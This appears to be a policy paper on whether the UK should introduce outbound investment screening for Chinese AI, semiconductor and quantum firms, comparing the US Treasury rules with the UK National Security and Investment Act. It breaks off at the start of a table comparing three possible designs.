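# Should the UK screen outbound investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology?

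## What outbound investment screening is and how the United States does it

Outbound investment screening means that a government reviews, requires notification of, or prohibits investments that its country's investors make abroad. Since January 2025, the United States has screened American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI). The British government has been considering a similar programme since June 2023. It already vets acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act), which also covers some outward investments, though Parliament did not design it for them. The American programme is an obvious model for a British one, and parts of it already bind people and companies in London.

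Outbound investment screening is meant to cover deals that two older tools, inbound screening and export controls, do not. Under inbound screening, officials review acquisitions of domestic businesses or assets, usually by foreign buyers. In the United States, an interagency body called the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this. Export controls use licensing rules to restrict which sensitive goods, software, technology and technical help can leave the country. For example, a Californian venture capital firm might buy a tenth of a chip design start-up in Shanghai, take a seat on its board and help it recruit. CFIUS would have nothing to review because no American company had changed hands, and the firm would not need an export licence as long as it handed over no controlled technology.

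Members of Congress have argued about this gap since 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), legislators considered outbound provisions for a 2018 law on foreign investment, but diluted or dropped them, partly under business pressure, and reformed export controls instead. A later bill would have had officials review outbound deals case by case, which some called a "reverse CFIUS", but the United States adopted a different system.

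### Why the money matters

The US government is concerned about the help that investors give companies as well as the money. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) summarises the 2023 executive order behind the programme as concerning countries that exploit American investment and the "intangible benefits" that often come with it and help companies succeed. An experienced investor introduces founders to customers and engineers, and helps them manage a growing firm. Having that investor as a shareholder also makes the next round of funding easier to raise. An investor can therefore help the Chinese military or intelligence services without exporting anything, by backing a firm that builds chips or AI systems they can use.

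This theory explains much of the programme's design. Treasury chose to concentrate on deals likely to bring both capital and intangible benefits. It left most stock market investment alone because someone who buys a few listed shares gives the company no advice or introductions. But Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If money alone does the damage, an exemption for passive holdings looks like a gap, and the Congressional Research Service has raised that question with legislators.

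### The executive order and the rules now in force

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. It named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a "country of concern", meaning one that the rules aim to keep from making military or intelligence gains. It covered three fields: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. U.S. Treasury (2024) published the detailed regulations on 15 November 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. Lawyers call them Part 850, after their place in the federal code.

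Part 850 applies to every "US person", meaning US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. It covers an investment if the target is a Chinese person or company engaged in a listed activity. "Chinese" includes firms with their headquarters, main place of business or registration in China, state bodies, and companies anywhere in which Chinese persons hold at least half the equity, voting rights or board votes. A holding company outside China can also count if it has a stake in such firms and they account for more than half its revenue, profit or spending.

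The rules cover more than share purchases:

- buying equity, or debt that can convert into equity
- lending on terms that carry a share of profits or a right to appoint directors
- building or buying operations in China that will do the listed work
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, wherever the venture sits
- putting money into a foreign fund that the investor knows is likely to invest in the three fields in China, if the fund then does so

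Publicly traded securities, registered index and mutual funds, and most derivatives are exempt. A passive stake in a private fund is also exempt if the investor has committed no more than $2 million or has a binding promise that the fund will not use the investor's money for a covered deal. An investor loses these exemptions if it gains rights beyond standard minority shareholder protections. Narrower exceptions include employee share awards, and buyouts that remove all the Chinese owners and leave the company outside the covered class. The Treasury Secretary can also exempt a deal on national interest grounds.

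US investors work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither, and officials do not approve or refuse deals one by one. The word "screening" therefore suggests more official scrutiny than the system involves. Investors must file any notification within 30 days after completion, and may receive only an electronic receipt in response. Claiming not to have known the facts about a target is risky, because Treasury considers what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed.

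Treasury can punish a breach with a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and can force the investor to sell. Wilful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Enforcement has been light so far. According to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), Treasury imposed its first penalty, $200,000 against Amidi LLC, in July 2026, a year and a half after the rules took effect. Treasury received about 100 notifications over roughly 21 months. That low number could mean that few such deals happen, that investors now avoid them, or that some go unreported.

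### The tests for chips, quantum and AI

Part 850 sorts deals by what the Chinese firm does. Deals are prohibited when the firm does work that Treasury considers an acute threat, and notifiable when the work is less sensitive.

| Field | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chips at or above the performance line in US export controls on advanced computing chips; chips that run at or below 4.5 kelvin; chip design software | Any other chip |
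| Chip fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 or more layers; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below; some exotic materials | Any other chip |
| Chip packaging | Advanced packaging, which stacks chips or joins them closely | Any other packaging |
| Chipmaking equipment | Tools for volume fabrication or volume advanced packaging; anything solely for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
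| Supercomputers | Machines above a set density of computing power (100 double-precision petaflops in 41,600 cubic feet) | None |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical components; sensors for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use; networks for linking quantum computers, for secure communication, or for those same state uses | None |
| AI | Systems solely designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use; systems whose training took more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if mostly on biological sequence data | Systems designed for those state uses among others; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control; systems whose training took more than 10^23 operations |

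A firm's presence on certain US government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, turns a notifiable deal into a prohibited one.

The AI row contains two kinds of test. One is based on what the system is for. The other is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, whatever its purpose, as a proxy for how capable the model is likely to be. An investor can at least ask a developer for that number. But if engineers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, it can move from the prohibited tier to the notifiable one while being just as useful to an army. Treasury anticipated some of this and promised to reassess the thresholds periodically, but its latest proposal would abandon them.

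### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Until late 2025 the programme rested on emergency powers and an executive order. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, put it into statute for seven years. The Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes that Venezuela is also added, but only for as long as the Maduro regime lasts. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Treasury must also set up a process for giving investors confidential feedback on whether a proposed investment is prohibited.

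Congress left the technical detail to Treasury, which published its proposal on 22 October 2026. The new rules, Part 851, would replace Part 850. Lawyers disagree about how much would change. The firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered, while WilmerHale titled its paper *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). On AI, at least, WilmerHale's description is more accurate, because the proposal would prohibit investment in any covered firm that develops an AI system (which the Trump administration calls a "super intelligence system"), whatever the system's purpose and however little computation was used to train it.

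*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), a note from the China research firm Rhodium Group, attributes the change to AI developing too fast for any single benchmark to separate advanced models from ordinary ones. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. A stake in a Chinese maker of AI-controlled warehouse robots, which might have required notification under Part 850, would therefore become illegal. The new definition removes the need to keep updating a threshold, but it treats harmless applications the same as weapons-targeting systems.

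The proposal would also widen the chip rules. It would prohibit investment in high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips, inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography (an older generation of chipmaking than extreme ultraviolet), and the optical components that link processors in AI data centres. Investors would have to notify Treasury of investments in equipment for older chips and for testing. The rules would cover biotechnology for the first time, with an immediate ban, although Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to require only notification at first and learn from the filings. The ban would cover biological systems used to make pharmaceutical compounds, as well as biofuels, sequencing technology and brain-computer interfaces, mostly without technical thresholds. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, reports that the proposal exempts licensing deals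 with Chinese firms, which would leave drug companies an important way to work with them.

Part 851 would also widen the definition of a Chinese firm. Part 850 already covers companies outside China if Chinese persons own half of them. Part 851 would add any company that a Chinese person can direct "by contract, or otherwise", and would take into account where a firm does its main business as well as where its managers sit. Rhodium Group connects this change to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore and took money from the American investor Benchmark Capital. Treasury struggled to justify reviewing that investment.

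Under the proposed rules, investments of $50,000 or less would no longer be covered. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Part 850 stays in force in the meantime, and the new rules would not apply to past deals.

### What the American rules already require in Britain

The London branch of an American bank is itself a US person, so it must follow the same rules as the head office. A British subsidiary is a separate company, and the duty falls on its American parent, which must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the subsidiary from making any investment that the parent could not lawfully make. When Treasury judges whether a parent has done enough, it considers factors such as staff training, internal controls and audits. The parent must also report the subsidiary's notifiable deals.

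A fund can count as a subsidiary even if no American company owns it, because Part 850 treats its general partner or investment adviser as its parent. A fund registered in Britain with mostly British money therefore comes under the same regime if its general partner or adviser is a US person. American investors in a fund whose general partner and adviser are British also have reason to care what it buys. Their simplest protection is the binding promise described above, so a London manager raising money in New York may have to accept American limits by contract.

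A US citizen or green card holder who is a director, officer or senior executive at a British fund also must not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for an American investor. Part 850 allows them to comply by recusing themselves. They must take no part in the decision, including making any recommendation, in negotiations with the target, or in reviewing, editing or signing the transaction documents. Colleagues who are not US persons can then go ahead with the deal.

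At present this duty applies only to prohibited deals. An American partner in London can lead an investment in a Chinese maker of older chips without telling the US government, provided the fund has no American parent. Under the October proposal, that partner would have to notify Treasury personally. The flat ban on AI would also require Americans to recuse themselves from deals with every covered Chinese AI developer, rather than only those involving a few military or very large systems. Rhodium Group expects the notification duty to complicate recusal, because executives would have to establish whether a deal is prohibited or notifiable before deciding whether to step aside or file. If a British fund has no American parent and has made no promise to American investors, its British partners can still sign a deal from which their American colleague must step aside.

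## The British government's position and what existing law can reach

British law would rarely stop those partners. Successive governments have declined to create a regime for screening outbound investment, though none has ruled one out. Their reasons have hardly changed since June 2023: harmful investments are probably few, evidence about them is scarce, and Britain prospers by staying open. They therefore think ministers should use existing powers before asking Parliament for new ones.

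### The case for using existing powers first

British ministers accept the American account of the danger. On 8 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and President Biden issued the Atlantic Declaration, a joint statement on economic cooperation. The UK government's short policy paper *Addressing the national security risks posed by certain types of outbound investment* (2023) followed. It shared the American aim of keeping companies' "capital and expertise" from strengthening the armed forces and intelligence services of countries of concern. The Department for Business and Trade would first gather evidence from companies and financial firms about outward direct investment (ODI), the official term for investment by UK persons in businesses or assets abroad, excluding small holdings of traded shares. The paper set no deadline. Biden signed his executive order seven weeks later.

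That December an MP asked what the department's policy was on British investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and which laws applied to it. In a reply republished in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Investment* (2023), Greg Hands, then a trade minister, said that officials were assessing the risk and had posted guidance online. He said the government supported trade and investment with China where this was consistent with national security, but he did not name any law.

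Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, gave a fuller account of the government's position on 18 April 2024 in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Economic Security* (2024). He called the freedom to invest overseas a fundamental source of British economic strength, and thought only "a small number" of outward investments might threaten national security. He conceded that the data was "extremely limited", so Britain had little evidence of the risk.

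There is a good argument for gathering evidence before legislating. Any screening regime makes work for investors whose deals are harmless, because they have to find out whether the rules apply to them. A government cannot judge whether that work is worth imposing unless it knows how many harmful deals take place. If the NSI Act and export controls already catch the worst cases, a new law would mostly duplicate them. Ministers who legislate without evidence may also set the wrong limits on what the law covers. The US Treasury is already proposing to abandon AI computing thresholds that took effect in January 2025.

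But the argument only justifies waiting until the government has gathered the evidence, and Dowden allowed 12 months for that. In that time the government would consult allies and businesses, work out how far existing tools could deal with the risk, and consider whether to go further. *Deputy Prime Minister to boost economic defences against threats*, a government press release issued the same day, announced a review team in the Department for Business and Trade. Dowden also promised security advice for investors and guidance on how the NSI Act applies to outward investment. The guidance came out in May.

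### What became of the assessment

Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the same position. When an MP asked that November what progress the department had made, trade minister Douglas Alexander said it was still talking to businesses and financial firms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Investment* (2024). He pointed to the May guidance and to security advice that two government agencies were updating, but reported no findings.

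The 12 months ended in April 2025, and the government does not appear to have published a result. The National Security Strategy and Trade Strategy it issued that June both reaffirmed that the NSI Act is central to economic security, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *UK Government Outlines Plans to Amend NSIA Mandatory Notification Sector Definitions* (2025). Officials may have finished the ODI assessment and kept it private, as the government did with much of its wider review of relations with China. The Independent reported that David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, said many details of that review would stay classified.

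Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, has not visibly changed the policy. CNA's *UK intends to remain open to Chinese investment while protecting national security* (2026) reports that Burnham's trade minister, Anas Sarwar, set out that position in September, but he was talking about investment into Britain. On 11 November Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, listed the government's economic security tools in a written answer, UK Parliament's *China* (2026). He included investment screening, procurement, export controls and sanctions enforcement, and did not mention outbound investment. The omission is weak evidence of the government's position, because the question was about Chinese state-owned firms in Britain's own financial sector.

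Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Burnham moved the Investment Security Unit, which runs the NSI Act system, from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department, formerly the Department for Business and Trade, took on the study of outward investment in 2023. It now also houses the officials who run the main power for intervening in such investment.

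### When the NSI Act applies to a deal abroad

The UK government's May 2024 guidance, *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions*, includes a section on outward investment. It clarified existing law and added no new restriction, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *UK Government Publishes Updated Guidance* (2024). Ministers can intervene in a foreign deal only if it meets three tests.

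The first requirement is a link to the UK. A foreign company is a "qualifying entity" if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. A regional office or research laboratory in Britain would be enough, as would exporting components to a British manufacturer. Land and equipment abroad, and intellectual property anywhere, are "qualifying assets" if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying goods or services to people there. An offshore wind farm outside British waters qualifies if it sends electricity to Britain.

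The buyer must also gain enough control. For a company, the buyer does so if its share of the stock or votes rises above 25%, above 50%, or to at least 75%. It also does so if it gains enough votes to pass or block company resolutions, or any right that gives it "material influence" over policy, such as a right to appoint directors who can shape strategy. A 10% stake would fall below the percentage thresholds, but a board seat might still bring the deal within the Act. For an asset, the buyer need only gain the right to use it or direct its use, or to do so more than before.

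Finally, a minister must reasonably suspect that the deal has created, or may create, a risk to national security, a term Parliament left undefined. The UK government's policy statement, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), explains how the government expects to apply the test. The harms it describes include deals that help hostile actors build military, intelligence or technological capabilities. Outbound screening is meant to prevent this harm, so the Act's purpose is wide enough to cover it.

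The factors that ministers weigh suit outward investment less well. They consider what the target does or could do, whether the buyer is dangerous, and how much control the buyer gains. This test was built around the danger that a hostile buyer might misuse the target, so ministers treat a larger stake as a greater risk. When a British investor buys into a Chinese firm, the worry is what the firm gains from the investor, and a reputable London fund would raise little concern as a buyer. Ministers decide case by case, so they could still give most weight to the target.

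If a deal passes all three tests, ministers can "call it in", which means opening a full national security assessment. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or unwind it. Unlike the US Treasury, they judge individual deals. Officials have 30 working days to review a notification once they accept it. If the deal is called in, the full assessment can take another 30 working days, plus 45 more if needed, and longer if the buyer agrees.

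Buyers must notify the government and wait for clearance only when they take a large enough holding in a company that does specified work in one of 17 sensitive areas, which include AI, computing hardware and quantum technology. Notification is voluntary for purchases of assets and for stakes that bring only material influence. Ministers can still call in a deal that nobody has notified, if they hear of it. According to the law firm Bristows, officials reviewed 1,220 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 54 (4.4%). Market monitoring led them to call in six more deals that nobody had notified.

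### The government's four examples

The guidance illustrates outward investment with four cases:

- Example 1: a British company buys a foreign one that has no premises in the UK but sells products and technical support to industrial customers there. The foreign company qualifies because of those sales.
- Example 2: a British company merges with a foreign one and has to share its intellectual property for joint research. The intellectual property is a qualifying asset, and notification is voluntary.
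- Example 3: a British company buys the foreign parent of a multinational group. The group has no presence in the UK, but one of its European subsidiaries provides services in a sensitive area to British companies. Notification is mandatory.
- Example 4: a British company forms a joint venture with a foreign business that has no UK presence and will gain access to sensitive British intellectual property and expertise. Ministers could call the deal in, and notification is voluntary.

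In Examples 1 and 3, the link to the UK is what the foreign company sells in the UK, and in Examples 2 and 4 it is British intellectual property going abroad. None of the examples involves a foreign company whose only link to the UK is a British investor's money and advice helping it grow.

Example 3 is hard to reconcile with another case in the same guidance, headed "Suppliers to a UK company". In that case, a foreign firm, Company A, works in a sensitive area and exports critical components to a British company in the same area. Another foreign firm wants to buy 75% of Company A. Ministers could call in the deal, but the buyer would not have to notify them, "not least because" Company A carries on no activities in the UK and only supplies goods or services to it. The European subsidiary in Example 3 also seems only to supply British customers from abroad, yet the buyer of its parent has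 to notify.

The two cases can be reconciled if the subsidiary does some of its work in the UK. Elsewhere in the guidance, the government treats a foreign firm as likely to qualify if its staff regularly travel to the UK to serve a client, much as they would from a regional office. A company can therefore be active in the UK without an office there. Company A, by contrast, only ships components. White & Case's *UK FDI*, a law firm's review of the latest figures, also describes mandatory notification as applying to targets that perform the specified activities in the UK. On that reading, Example 3 omits the deciding fact, which is that the subsidiary does some of its work in the UK. A British buyer in a similar position would be wise to ask the Investment Security Unit before completing the acquisition.

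### A stake in a Beijing chip designer

Suppose that a London fund with no American parent, partners or investors buys 30% of a Beijing company that designs AI chips. If the company has no activities or customers in the UK, it is not a qualifying entity and ministers cannot call the deal in, even though the stake is above the 25% threshold and chip design is plainly sensitive. The fund's location makes no difference, because the guidance lists having "owners or investors who are based in the UK" among the facts that are unlikely to bring a foreign company into scope. The same list includes buying from British suppliers and listing securities on a London market.

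The fund also has no duty to tell anyone about the deal. The government can demand information under the NSI Act only where it is relevant to the Act's functions, and a deal outside the Act's scope probably would not qualify. This helps explain Dowden's lack of data, since nobody has to report the deals that the assessment most needed to count.

US rules would bar an American fund from making the same purchase if the chips were advanced enough, and would otherwise require it to notify the US Treasury. Both rules would apply whether or not the chip designer had customers in the United States.

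If the Beijing designer starts selling chips to a manufacturer in Leeds, it becomes a qualifying entity and ministers could call in the fund's purchase. Under the reasoning in the Company A case, notification would still be voluntary. The power therefore covers a Chinese firm with a few British customers but not one that sells only to the Chinese army, which is the opposite of an outbound regime's aim.

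Now suppose that a British chip company, rather than a fund, forms a joint venture with the Beijing designer and contributes its own intellectual property. This resembles Example 4. The intellectual property is a qualifying asset because the British company uses it in its UK business, and the venture would gain a right to use it. Ministers could call the deal in and block it, though neither side would have to notify them. The American rules would also cover an American company's joint venture with the designer if the venture was going to do listed work, even if the American company contributed only cash.

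### Blocked transfers of British know-how

Ministers have blocked a joint venture of this kind, though in a different technology. Versarien, a British advanced materials company, was to form a venture with Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, a Chinese firm founded in 2024. According to *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds* (Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch, 2025), the two companies planned to combine their work on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, to develop products for the car and battery industries.

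The order took effect on 20 August 2025 and, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025), barred both the venture and the Chinese partner from acquiring or using Versarien's graphene assets. It also covered assets available to Versarien through its access to British graphene companies and universities. The minister said the order was meant to protect know-how and intellectual property with "dual-use applications", meaning civilian and military ones. The partners then dropped the venture. The minister revoked the order because there was no longer an acquisition to prevent, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2026).

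Ministers made nine final orders in 2025–26, and only the one on this joint venture prohibited a deal, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The order is weak evidence that the Act can control outward investment, because the joint venture was to be a British company and the minister was worried about Chinese access to British technology.

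The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was similar. The University of Manchester had agreed to license vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, according to the law firm Linklaters' *First deal blocked under UK's NSIA*. The British power is wider in this respect than the American investment rules, because ministers can block a licence that involves no investment.

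### The changes now under way

The government is revising the list of sensitive areas. It announced its decisions in March 2026 in its response to a consultation on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). For AI, it plans to focus mandatory notification on companies that create or modify AI systems and exclude most that only use them. Semiconductors would get their own category, which would add advanced packaging and more of the chip design process.

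Neither change is law yet. The UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* explains that the current definitions stay in force until new regulations take effect, and the law firm BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) still listed the reforms as forthcoming in September 2026. The reforms would change which buyers have to notify the government but not the test for a link to the UK, so the London fund could still buy its 30% of the Beijing designer without telling the government.

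## The arguments for and against a new British regime

Supporters of a new regime want the government at least to be told about purchases like the London fund's, and to block some of them. Sceptics doubt that such deals are common enough to justify new duties for every investor in the field, though neither side has good figures on how common they are.

### The case for new controls

The most direct British call for outbound screening comes from the China Strategic Risks Institute, a non-profit research group. In *Implementing the UK's 'China audit'*, Goodman and Yeh (2024) called it "the obvious gap in the UK's economic security toolkit". They expect semiconductors, quantum technology and AI all to be critical to the next generation of warfare and espionage. They also worry that if Chinese chip factories caught up with Taiwan's, Beijing might be more willing to coerce the island, which would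 harm Britain's economic and strategic interests. On this view, a British investor who helps a Chinese chipmaker grow adds a little to that risk.

Goodman and Yeh also wrote that Britain has "no means" to regulate outward investment in other countries' strategic capabilities. That is too strong, because the NSI Act covers deals with a link to the UK, but it is accurate for the London fund. They asked only that the Labour government's review of relations with China establish how far British investment supports Chinese military and intelligence technology, as part of deciding whether to screen such investment.

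The other main argument is that a duty to report deals would supply the missing data. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, made this argument for the United States at an event recorded in FDD's *Bolstering American Economic Statecraft* (2023). He said he did not care how many Americans invested in Burger King or Starbucks in China, but that for quantum computing, AI and advanced semiconductors the first step was to "get some visibility". The argument is stronger in Britain, where ministers give the lack of data as a reason for not legislating. Their inquiry has relied on conversations with businesses, and investors have no reason to volunteer embarrassing holdings. If ministers can get the evidence they want only by legislating, they could wait for it indefinitely.

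Campaigners on Hong Kong and human rights focus instead on investment by pension funds. Hong Kong Watch's *Submission to the House of Lords* warned that British pension funds could be working against national security if they finance companies in partnership with the Chinese military. Pension funds mostly buy shares and bonds on public markets and rarely join boards or advise founders, so this argument depends on the money itself doing harm.

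In November 2024, Lord Alton, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked ministers whether they planned to restrict British investment in Chinese military-linked companies connected with activity in the Taiwan Strait and South China Sea, and how they would choose the companies. Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the government kept potential sanctions "under close review" and would not speculate about future ones (Alton, 2024, *Taiwan*). She did not mention the Department for Business and Trade's study of outward investment, then in its eighth month. She treated the question as one about sanctions, which forbid dealings with people or companies the government names, whatever technology is involved. Hong Kong Watch has asked for sanctions of this sort on Hong Kong officials, possibly including bans on investing in companies they own.

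Concern about China does not always lead to calls for screening. In *Putting trade and investment with China into perspective*, a paper for the Council on Geostrategy think tank, Parton (2025) argued that trade and investment should continue but that national security should come first, with "red lines" that Britain would not negotiate away. A ban on investing in Chinese military AI would fit that principle, but so would tougher export controls with no investment rules.

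### What parliamentary committees have asked for

Individual members of both Houses have pressed ministers on outward investment, but the Business and Trade Sub-Committee, the committee best placed to do so, has concentrated on other issues. In July 2025 it took evidence for its *UK Economic Security* (2025) inquiry from Pat McFadden, the minister who then decided NSI Act cases, and Douglas Alexander, the trade minister. McFadden said nobody could be confident that the investment regime was fit for the future. Neither the ministers nor the MPs raised outbound screening.

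The Business and Trade Sub-Committee published the inquiry's final report, *Toward a new doctrine for economic security*, in November 2025. The MPs called for an Economic Security Bill, a dedicated minister and a new office to coordinate policy. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *UK Parliament calls for a new approach to economic security*, does not list outbound screening among their recommendations, though it mentions "outbound tools" among the American measures that the MPs compared with Britain's. *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2025), a digest by Beyond the Vote, a website that follows Parliament, does not list outbound screening among the recommendations either.

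In February 2026 the government fully accepted four of the 25 recommendations and rejected the proposed Economic Security Bill, according to Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026). The paper's account of the government's reply does not mention outbound investment, but the rejection matters because the bill would have been an obvious place to put an outbound regime.

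The same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *China and the UK economy* (2026) on 2 November. It wants the government to sort economic dealings with China into red, amber and green zones. The red zone would contain a few capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies, and would be "off limits to Chinese trade and investment". This refers to what China may buy, own or supply in Britain, not to British investment in Chinese AI. Neither the report's summary nor its chapter headings mention outbound screening, and the stronger investment power the committee seeks is for continuous review of foreign ownership of British assets.

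The committee also warned that if Britain has no China strategy of its own, Washington or Beijing will set the terms of the relationship. This has partly happened with outward investment, because American rules already limit what many London investors may buy.

### The case against, or for a narrow scheme

Businesses have had little occasion to state a position on outbound screening, because the government does not appear to have held an open public consultation on it. In April 2024, it promised a consultation on export controls for emerging technologies but only a review team for outbound investment.

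Responses to the government's 2026 call for input on anti-coercion powers do not show whether companies would support outbound screening. Anti-coercion powers let a government retaliate when another country uses trade to put pressure on it. They can include limits on investment, so they are easily confused with outbound screening, but a company could support retaliation against China and still oppose having to report its own deals there.

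Most of the evidence about cost therefore comes from inbound screening. TheCityUK's *Foreign direct investment and national security regimes* (2025), which the finance industry body wrote with the law firm Freshfields, criticises the NSI Act because it "casts a very wide net". British officials received 906 notifications in 2023–24, compared with about 300 each in Germany and France. Of those they reviewed, they cleared 95.6% without an in-depth assessment. Each notified deal needed at least a month's review. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *UK investment screening* (2026) also reports evidence that the existing regime captures low-risk activity and adds costs.

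These complaints would apply only in part to outbound screening. Much of the cost TheCityUK describes comes from waiting for clearance, which investors would avoid if they filed a form after the deal, as the American rules require. They would still face the cost of working out whether the rules apply. That cost might be higher for outward deals, because it is often harder for a British investor to find out what a Chinese start-up is doing, and for whom, than for a foreign buyer to examine a company in Cambridge.

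TheCityUK also wants the NSI Act limited to companies with a significant presence in the UK, such as a British registration or subsidiary. This would spare investors many unnecessary filings. But it would also remove ministers' power over investment in, for example, a Beijing chip designer that sells to a manufacturer in Leeds but has no significant UK presence. The government would therefore lose some of its power over outward investment, while arguing that its existing powers may be enough.

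A related complaint is that definitions are unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Outbound Investment Screening Would Be a Mistake*, an article about an American bill of 2022, objected that investors might not know that a deal could create an "unacceptable risk". The Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022) proposed covering only the deals with the highest security risk, defining them in terms that companies can understand, and not duplicating other tools. The US Treasury's 2025 rules went some way towards this with numerical tests for chips and AI, but the Treasury now wants to drop the AI numbers. When MPs asked McFadden to define economic security, he said that the more specific a definition is, the greater the danger that events overtake it. A British scheme would also have to choose between precise tests that need constant revision and broad ones that catch harmless companies.

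The broadest objection is that screening would harm London's openness. Rain Newton-Smith, head of the CBI business lobby, told the Business and Trade Committee in 2026 that her members think the UK cannot have a growth strategy without a China strategy. But she was arguing for trade in general, and a scheme confined to a few technologies would not affect most of it. A broad scheme could do more damage. Rhodium Group's *An Outbound Investment Screening* (2022) warned that the American bill of the time could speed up a shift, already visible, from direct investment in China towards passive holdings of securities. That shift would be a partial success if the main danger is the advice investors give Chinese companies, because passive investors give less of it.

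Sceptics can also argue that export controls already deal with the transfer of technology. But British controls are narrower than American ones, as Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer, told MPs in May 2026 in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). American rules still apply to a sensitive item after it leaves the country. They also treat showing controlled technology to certain foreign nationals inside the United States as an export, which British rules would not necessarily do.

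Ron Black, a former chief executive of the British chip designer Imagination Technologies, gave the same hearing an example of how to get around such rules. One company licenses a graphics chip design to a customer for consumer electronics. Another sells that customer design services and shows it how to adapt the chip for military surveillance and targeting. Both transactions are legal, but together they supply a military chip.

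Black's example counts against relying on current export controls, but it does not show that Britain needs investment rules. Outbound screening would miss both transactions, because neither company invests in the customer. Better export controls might catch them. The case for screening is stronger where an investor gives a Chinese firm only money, advice and introductions, because no plausible export rule would stop that.

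### How much British money is involved

Clifford Chance's *The UK Government is considering national security screening of outbound investments* (2024) warned that active screening could have a significant impact on UK-based investors, who hold £14 trillion of assets overseas. That figure is the largest in the debate but of little use, because it covers all countries and all kinds of asset, including American government bonds and French office blocks. It helps explain why investors would worry about a very broad law, but the government has published no figure for their holdings in Chinese AI, chip or quantum companies.

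The limited evidence suggests that little UK investment goes into China. At the May 2026 hearing, an MP asked Sam Goodman, co-author of the 2024 call for screening, whether much did. "A little bit, yes," he said, adding that most of it went through Hong Kong into the stock exchange there. This was an informed impression rather than a measurement, and it covered all industries. But Goodman advocates screening, so he had no reason to understate the amount.

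In September 2026, Hong Kong Watch estimated Western investment in sanctioned Chinese entities at $8.8 billion. The figure does not show how much of that investment is British, and it may include companies sanctioned for reasons unrelated to advanced technology.

Official statistics also do not show how much British investors put into Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Under the usual international definition, a stake counts as direct investment only if it carries at least 10% of the votes, and statisticians normally record it against the first country the money enters. A London fund's purchase of 5% of a Shenzhen robotics firm would therefore not appear as direct investment, and a 30% stake bought through a Cayman Islands holding company would normally be recorded as investment in the Cayman Islands. Standard industry categories are also too broad to separate AI developers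 from other software companies.

A small total of British investment in these Chinese technologies would weaken the case for a large bureaucracy, but would not prove that the risk is small. If the danger is that investors pass on expertise, one well-connected investor in a start-up developing sensitive technology could pose a greater risk than a billion pounds of shares in Chinese banks. Ministers would need to know which companies received British money and what else the investors provided, such as expertise or contacts.

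### Comparing three designs

Britain could require investors to notify certain deals, prohibit a narrow class of them, or publish a list of companies in which nobody may invest. The table applies each design to two investments: the London fund's 30% stake in a Beijing designer of AI chips, and a pension fund's purchase of listed shares in a Chinese military supplier. It assumes that the first two designs would exempt publicly traded shares, as the American rules do.

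| Design | Stake in the chip designer | Listed shares in the military supplier | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
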